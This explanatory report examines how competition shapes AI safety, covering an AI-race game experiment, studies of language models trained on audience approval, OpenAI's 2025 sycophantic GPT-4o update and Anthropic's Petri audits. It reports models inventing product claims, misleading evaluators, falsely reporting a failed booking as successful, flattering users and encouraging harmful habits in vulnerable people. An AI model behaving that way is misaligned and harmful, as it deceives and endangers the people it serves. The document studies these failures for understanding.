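Each player ran an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a higher immediate payoff. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

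The game lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Winners could also suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers did not face this risk and kept their small earnings from each round.

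Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. But a single Unsafe move is still very tempting at the higher levels. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, it wins the race by half a step. Even at the 90% maximum, it carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player who makes it can expect about 99 units.

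### The hypotheses that failed

From the second round on, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more Safe play at 90%. Before the race, players had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles did not play the race differently.

The researchers added the 10% group only after seeing how people behaved in the other two. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison, so players may have paid some attention to the risk. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for players' backgrounds and account for paired players influencing each other. The groups also played at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only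 23% of the 60% group.

### What players seemed to respond to

In the main regressions, which cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.3 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so about 70% of the time.

That figure is an average over different situations. For a player who is level with the rival and has just chosen Safe, the main model gives a ratio of 1.8. The preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, gives only 1.3 for a similar player, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). If some pairs are more reckless than others, both players in those pairs will tend to choose Unsafe, which can look like copying. The true effect of a rival's move could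 therefore be well below 2.3.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, despite the title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third (*p* = 0.048). Combining the paper's coefficients for the other situations gives a different picture:

| Previous moves | Odds of choosing Unsafe, for each step further behind |
|---|---|
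| Both Safe | × 1.34 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | × 1.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | × 0.84 |
| Both Unsafe | × 0.81 |

Players who were behind were somewhat *less* likely to choose Unsafe again after an Unsafe move of their own. In a simpler model with one effect for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development therefore fits only one of the four situations. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and did find more Unsafe play among people who were behind. But they used the same games, and their team included both original researchers.

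Players who opened with Unsafe also had higher odds of choosing it later, 1.2 to 1.3 times those of other players depending on the model, though the result is only marginally significant in the fullest model. All of these findings are associations. The experiment did not assign rivals' moves at random, and most of the variation from round to round remains unexplained.

### One game, round by round

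A made-up game shows how copying can trap two players. Ana and Ben are in the 60% group, and their game happens to end after five rounds.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana's total steps | Ben's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 6.5 | 7 |

Ben gets half a step ahead in the second round. Ana sees this and switches to Unsafe, but she never catches up because Ben keeps choosing Unsafe too. Ben can't return to Safe without letting her draw level, and she can't return to it without falling further behind.

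Ben wins, but he has chosen Unsafe in four of the five rounds and has a 48% chance of losing everything. His 109.4 units are therefore worth about 57 on average. If both players had chosen Safe throughout, he would have had 55 for certain. Ben's early move has gained him only about 2 units on average and has left Ana with 7.6 instead of 55.

### Why copying might survive

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model where 100 simulated players tend to imitate whoever earns more and occasionally change strategy at random. There are four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the rival, and start Unsafe and then copy the rival. When players follow earnings closely, always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, starting Unsafe and then copying dominates at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying dominates at 90%. Always Safe never lasts because a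 single Unsafe move beats it.

When the risk of a setback is 90%, starting Safe and then copying the rival does well because it loses to an Unsafe rival. It falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it never wins and therefore never faces the setback.

Pham and colleagues report that, with these settings, the model predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. The participants chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. To get close to the participants' figures, the researchers had to make the simulated players much less sensitive to earnings and more likely to switch at random. The model shows that copying can persist in a race like this one, but it is weak evidence that the participants followed these four strategies.

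### How much carries over to companies

The biggest difference from a real AI race is that setbacks in the game harmed only the winner, and only if the winner had taken risks. These players therefore had more reason to be careful than a company whose accidents also hurt outsiders. Losing the game also protected players from setbacks, whereas losing a real race would not protect a company from a catastrophe that affected everyone.

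The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, rather than from among executives, and their average age was 28. The experiment was designed to last about 20 minutes, with up to two minutes for each decision and a maximum bonus of £5. Participants had no customers, regulators or staff to answer to. It is unclear which way these differences bias the results. People may take more risks with a small bonus than with a company, but executives may also feel far more pressure to win.

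Different players can behave very differently under the same rules. Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. But the models are a poor guide to human behaviour and may not always understand the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model tested separately from the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

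The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Some players may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in each round. To test the effect of competition, the researchers would have needed a group of players who each developed the same technology without a rival.

The copying is the finding most likely to apply outside the experiment. Other researchers have often found similar tit-for-tat behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so it probably isn't specific to this game. If companies behave similarly, one that visibly cuts corners on safety makes its rivals more likely to do the same, and visible restraint may also spread. That is a reason to make safety work easier for competitors to observe, but the experiment did not test whether that would help.

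### When people play laboratories and governments

Intelligence Rising, a board game about the development of advanced AI, has a richer setting than the experiment but is far less controlled. Players take the roles of government leaders and company executives, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). They usually form four teams, which represent governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They play with cards and dice for four to five hours.

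*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played over four years. Axios reports that the companies in these games generally ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally.

In the board game, governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a powerful system. The online experiment could not have produced this result, because a player who was behind could only choose between Safe and Unsafe. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the board game's creators, told Axios that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables.

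These results are striking, but they rest on the experiences of the facilitators who oversaw the games, which are much weaker evidence than the experiment provides. Because the game is about an AI race, facilitators may more easily remember the sessions in which one broke out. The designers also decided how much players gave up by being cautious and how likely caution was to work, and players who expect a race may start one. The companies in the game generally ended up racing, which is a reason to take the danger seriously but is little evidence of how often real companies would do the same.

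A separate exercise at RAND suggests that participants' beliefs about AI affect whether they race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who expected a large advantage from arriving first favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

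In the online race, by contrast, players' taste for gambling did not predict how they played. The two findings are compatible, because a person's attitude to risk differs from their estimate of it. Every player in the online race knew the size of the prize and exactly how each Unsafe move changed the chance of a setback. Real developers have to guess at both, and those who guess differently may behave very differently even if they are equally cautious.

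## Language models trained to win customers, voters and followers

In the race models and the online game, someone decides that a company should be less careful, but competition can also change an AI system without such a decision. A company that trains its model on whatever wins customers may make it less honest without meaning to. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became slightly more popular, and in most cases they also produced more falsehoods and other harmful content.

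Moloch is a god in the Bible who demanded child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) traces El and Zou's use of the name to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about races to the bottom.

### How the experiment worked

El and Zou, of Stanford University, used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to write persuasively but stay faithful to the source.

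According to DeepLearning.AI's *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 personas drawn from film characters, such as a bitter British actor who hated being typecast. Each persona read two texts based on the same source and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. The text that most personas chose won.

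El and Zou then trained copies of the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate only the winning texts. With *text feedback*, it also learns to predict what the audience members thought before they chose. A training run took one to two hours on a single graphics processor, so almost any company could use the method.

A larger model, GPT-4o, judged each text by answering a yes-or-no question about it. It checked sales pitches for unfair or deceptive practices, in the language of US consumer law, campaign statements for charged populist phrases such as "the system is broken", and posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. Disinformation, in both campaign statements and posts, meant only a number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. This definition would miss a false statement without a number, and it would count a correct figure that the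 model writing the text knew from elsewhere.

In one example, the model pitched a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch did not mention the case's material. After training with text feedback, the model praised the case's soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

### What the percentages mean

In El and Zou's best-known figures, harm rose along with popularity. Sales rose 6.3%, while deceptive marketing rose 14.0%. Vote share rose 4.9%, while disinformation rose 22.3% and populist rhetoric 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose 7.5%, while disinformation rose 188.6% and promotion of harmful behaviour 16.3%.

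The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model. "Sales up 6.3%" means simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The increases in harm are relative to the rate before training, which was often very low. The 188.6% increase, for example, was from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. A commenter on Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of that figure, with some justification.

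The sales and election figures also combine results from separate training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive pitches by only 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deceptive pitches came from Llama with text feedback. In the election task, the gain in votes came from Llama, but both increases in harm came from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from a single run. The table below matches each gain with the harm from the same run.

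| Task, model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Share of texts with harmful content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Deceptive marketing 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Deceptive marketing 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populist rhetoric 23.0% → 25.0% |
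| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.0%; populist rhetoric 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; harmful behaviour 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; harmful behaviour 1.0% → 1.4% |

Each rate is an average of three runs, and some increases are small compared with the variation between runs. The untrained Llama's rate of deceptive pitches ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, and the rate after text feedback ranged from 2.54% to 2.73%. The evidence is much stronger for populist rhetoric and for Qwen's disinformation, where the ranges before and after training do not overlap.

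El and Zou checked the automated judge by labelling 20 texts by hand for each question. Its answers matched their labels on 18 of 20 texts for four of the questions and on 16 of 20 for harmful behaviour. Such a small sample cannot rule out false alarms in 2% or 3% of harmless texts, which would make them as common as most of the harms El and Zou were trying to measure. However, false alarms would explain the increases only if training made them more common.

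### Where harm did not rise

Llama's social media posts became more popular after training but contained less disinformation: 15% less with rejection fine-tuning and 29% less with text feedback. Llama had started with far more invented figures than Qwen. After text feedback the two models ended up at similar rates, so this audience may simply have liked a certain amount of numerical detail.

Qwen's sales pitches fit poorly with the idea of a bargain in which a model becomes less honest but wins more often. Deceptive pitches increased by 57% and 40% under the two methods, but the model had almost no advantage, winning only 50.1% and 50.5% of its contests.

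El and Zou repeated the experiment, but had GPT-4o mini play people described by short demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city) instead of film characters. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience. Deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric still increased in every case. Election disinformation was unchanged on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou's conclusion that competitive training "consistently erodes alignment" is therefore too strong, since whether a model becomes less honest depends partly on who is judging it.

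The experiment also had no comparison group of models trained on randomly chosen texts, so some of the changes could have come from the extra training itself rather than from the audience's preferences.

### Why approval can reward falsehoods

Approval is a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what the operator wants. A shop may want pitches that are both honest and persuasive, but a customer's choice between two pitches measures only how persuasive they are. The prompt includes an instruction to be truthful, but that instruction has no effect on which pitch the customer chooses.

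Suppose that 2% of pitches contain an invented detail and that such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. In random pairs, the winner will contain an invented detail if both pitches do, or if only one does and it wins. The share of such winners is

0.02² + 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.6 ≈ 2.4%.

A model that learns to imitate the winners will then invent details about a fifth more often. If the audience instead preferred the honest pitch 60% of the time, the share of pitches with invented details would fall to 1.6%, so the same training would make the model more honest. Even if the audience always chose the pitch with the invented detail, one round of this training could only double that share. Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, so the model probably also learned something broader, such as a more specific style in which invented figures are common.

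The problem also occurs with real human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages, rewarding it with a score that imitated human approval. Human evaluators with three minutes per question then approved its answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

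#### A test with prosecutors and jurors

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to independently replicating El and Zou's result. It used historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with one model playing a prosecutor and another a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify than in an ordinary sales pitch. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far it moved the juror towards a conviction.

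Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutor went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. It also fabricated more claims when Wei and colleagues had it sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks it had not been trained on. The tactics associated with the largest shifts in belief included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change their mind, as well as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so the model was free to use any that worked and were easy to find.

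Before training, a detailed list of forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced the use of those tactics by 6% in one model and 14% in another, but the effect faded as training went on. In some cases the model correctly identified the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning but still used them in its argument.

Adding a penalty to the reward worked much better. It cut the number of misaligned tactics by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter, far less than without the penalty. This loss of performance, called an alignment tax, matters in a market because a firm that uses the penalty has a less persuasive sales model than a rival that doesn't.

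Some of the fabrication was closer to incompetence than to divergent goals, because the models became worse at recognising their own inventions as training went on. But when Wei and colleagues trained the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, while still rewarding only persuasion, the models used misaligned tactics about as often as before.

The main models in this test were also small. Stronger ones might behave better, though there is some reason to doubt it. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined messages between twelve models running simulated businesses and found that more capable models were no less likely to send misaligned messages, most of which were false factual claims. Models can also start making false claims without being retrained. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by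 Ying and colleagues in which agents that bid for contracts could rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

### Whether people like the falsehoods

El and Zou tested one trained version of Llama by showing 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated customers' rate of 55.9%. This is some evidence that the simulation reflects people's preferences, but the significance test treats all 925 choices as independent even though each person made about 25 of them.

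Only 2.6% of that model's pitches were deceptive by the judge's count, which would be one or two of the 49, so something else must have made most of them more attractive. The deception may have been a side effect, and the result does not show that people prefer to be deceived.

A much larger study of political persuasion found a similar pattern. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to language models about political issues. In one experiment, a scoring model picked the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn. For the open models they tested, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

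When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, however, it made more inaccurate claims without persuading people any better. Models persuaded people by making more checkable claims, and those that made more also tended to get more wrong. If inaccuracy is mostly a by-product, a company could remove it without losing much of its audience. Wei and colleagues' penalty reduced persuasiveness by more than this would suggest, perhaps because their juror was a model that could be persuaded by fabricated evidence, or because the penalty covered many tactics besides falsehood.

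### What an audience can see

These experiments show how popularity can fail as a safeguard when approval also shapes the system. Needing customers or votes normally gives a company or a politician a reason not to harm those people. But if the audience slightly prefers a text with an invented detail, its approval selects for the divergence it should prevent.

Training a model to win approval may do damage that most of its audience cannot see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users' ratings. One model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, since they could not see the error and rated the good news more highly. In conversations that resembled therapy, a model learned to identify the users who rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits and to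 encourage them, even when they made up just 2% of users. It gave everyone else appropriate advice, so most users would have approved of it. OpenAI also had trouble with user approval in 2025, when a version of ChatGPT began flattering people.

Companies already train models on real audiences. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained to write advertisements that people click on. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those with the model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. Advertisers can edit or reject each suggestion, so a person who knows the product can catch an invented feature before customers see it, whereas the simulated shops had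 no such person. Suppliers can also refuse to do this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

Approval is a better guide when people give it after finding out what they have bought. El and Zou point out that real users, unlike the personas in their study, can check claims elsewhere and punish fabrication. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where AI sellers wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the sellers invented features in 63% to 80% of listings, despite instructions to be honest. When customers' complaints could lower a seller's rating and its later sales, the sellers invented far less, but only if a note also prompted them to reconsider their behaviour after their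 rating fell. Explaining the rating system in the instructions did not have the same effect.

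## OpenAI's flattering chatbot, 2025 to 2026

GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and made the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT. In April 2025 an update made it markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users even when this was untruthful or against their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but the earlier version it restored also flattered people. When OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o altogether that August, customers protested so strongly that the company brought it back and took another six months to retire it. Unlike the simulated shops and election campaigns, this case involved a product with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI has published its own account of what went wrong.

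### Four days in April

The rollout started on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users soon began baiting it. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima.

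On Sunday night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This quick correction was easier because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version, and because anyone could see the fault in a screenshot.

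### How users' ratings entered the training

OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used more recent information and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

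An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much the users' ratings count:

| Weight of users' ratings | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

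If the weight starts at 10% and two changes each add 10 percentage points, the candid answer still scores higher after either change alone. After both, training favours flattery, although nobody wanted it to and each change passed its own test.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer when it arrived, which may be months before the effects of bad advice appear. The problem probably began before the thumbs-up signal was added. People involved in the training told the Journal that earlier updates to GPT-4o had used millions of users' comparisons of two slightly different answers.

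### Good results and a bad feeling

The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before any user sees a model, generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

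OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, in which a company gives a small share of users a new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. One candidate, which staff came to call HH, did best. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But the test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to what the model had just been trained to maximise. It was therefore a poor check on the training, because a model trained to please users should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good.

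The last check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a channel on the company's Slack to discuss sycophancy.

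In both versions, OpenAI knew that some of its own experts were uneasy about the update. It had to choose between their impressions, which no measurement supported, and several measurements that favoured a release. OpenAI says it went ahead because the users who tried the update had liked it, and now calls this "the wrong call".

### What is documented about commercial pressure

By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. People at OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Both facts come from press interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. OpenAI has confirmed that usage patterns were part of the test that favoured the update.

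OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG. It was one of the last couple of updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding by returning to an older version. OpenAI thus avoided an alignment tax, meaning a loss of capability in exchange for better alignment.

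The claim that fear of competitors caused the April release is only an inference. OpenAI's post-mortem does not mention rivals. The Times describes pressure from investors and Google as background, but quotes no employee saying that it decided the release. The most explicit evidence of competitive pressure comes from October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. His message cannot explain a decision made six months earlier, but it shows that OpenAI later treated users' weak response to a safer model as a commercial problem.

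OpenAI rejects the idea that it simply wants people to spend more time with ChatGPT. A spokesperson said that the company tracks whether users return as a sign that they find the product useful. That is often why people return, but some may do so because they have become dependent. In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. Whatever the cause, a measure based on return visits counts these users as successes.

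### How users brought the model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). One aim was to spare users a confusing menu of models. GPT-5 was also less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, at a time when news reports of chatbot users losing touch with reality were accumulating.

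Many users were furious. One said they relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and "emotional nuance" and did not need a professional coding model. The next day, Altman promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August every paying customer had it back. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the reversal to lost subscribers. Altman wrote in a post that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*).

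At a public question session in late October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want, but he promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. In April OpenAI had been unsure about an update, but by October it was selling access to a model that it believed was harming some of its users. Other users said the model had helped them, which gave OpenAI an argument for selling it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

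OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". The company said it was retiring the model because newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to people the Journal describes as briefed on the decision, officials said in internal meetings that another reason was OpenAI's difficulty in containing the model's potential for harm.

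Usage was low partly because OpenAI had restricted access. Free users had lost the model in August, and those paying at least $20 a month had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that more than 20,000 people had signed petitions against the retirement and that some users had begun building their own versions. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use GPT-4o in customised chatbots until 3 April, and outside developers could still build products on it after that.

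Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o was trying to avoid removal. Training on approval made people fond of it, and OpenAI then had to choose between upsetting paying customers and keeping a model it had reason to distrust. In April, complaints had instead helped to get HH removed in a few days. Both times OpenAI responded to the users who spoke up, who were not necessarily the ones at risk. Someone who believes a chatbot's flattery has no reason to complain about it, and in early 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

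### The harms alleged in court

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline to him, but also discouraged him from telling his family and, at the end, gave him practical instructions. These conversations about suicide began in March, before OpenAI released HH, the update it later withdrew. HH was in general use for only a few days, so most of the alleged harm must involve earlier and later versions.

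By early 2026 a California judge had decided to combine 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o put engagement ahead of safety and, in one mother's case, that it coached her son towards suicide. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was still improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. The plaintiffs' lawyers believe their lawsuits pushed the company into retiring the model.

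The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and says that most involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default in the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than its competitors. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This indicates how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but without a similar figure for people who don't use chatbots, the estimate can't show how many it has made ill.

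The litigation has since grown well beyond GPT-4o. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in a coordinated action on 14 October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta had recently settled over teenagers and social media. In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* treated it as an open question whether the law can hold the developer responsible. How much liability deters OpenAI therefore remains uncertain more than a year after the first of these deaths.

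### The argument that competition improves alignment

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, agrees that AI companies are racing, but argues that the pressure to release new models has also given them powerful incentives to build tools that find and fix misbehaviour. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that nobody knows in advance what will be safe, and that societies find out by trying things, with each correction making the next one easier. On this view, stopping because the next step might be dangerous would keep societies from learning how to manage the danger.

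Parts of GPT-4o's history fit this well. OpenAI corrected the update within days, added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and within four months had a better model, GPT-5. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. Commercial incentives may work even better in other parts of the market. A business that pays for an AI agent to do its accounts doesn't need flattery and has good reason to leave a supplier whose agent lies about its work. Tsoy's travel agencies invest in reliability for a similar reason.

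Rinehart's main evidence is that scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply during 2025 while the models became more capable. The scores come from Petri, an automated auditing tool made by Anthropic. Researchers give Petri a short description of a situation, such as an AI agent finding evidence of fraud in a company's files. An auditor model then talks to the model under test over many turns, playing the users and simulating the tools. Another model reads the conversation and scores it for deception, sycophancy and other faults.

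### What the audits found

The original scores support his description of the trend. In the first published audit, from 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in 111 situations. GPT-4o was among the four worst for misaligned behaviour overall, at about 0.42 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.15. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 situations, two auditors and three judges, giving each model 1,086 scores. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Two of the three judges came from Anthropic's competitors, which makes simple favouritism towards its own models less likely.

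However, Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the chosen situations give a model the chance to misbehave. In the first audit, the highest sycophancy scores belonged to Claude Opus 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, not GPT-4o, and every model scored below about 0.04. Anthropic tested the models through a public API, so its GPT-4o may have differed from the one in ChatGPT. Still, a buyer who relied on this measure would have had no warning about GPT-4o, which was already notorious for flattery.

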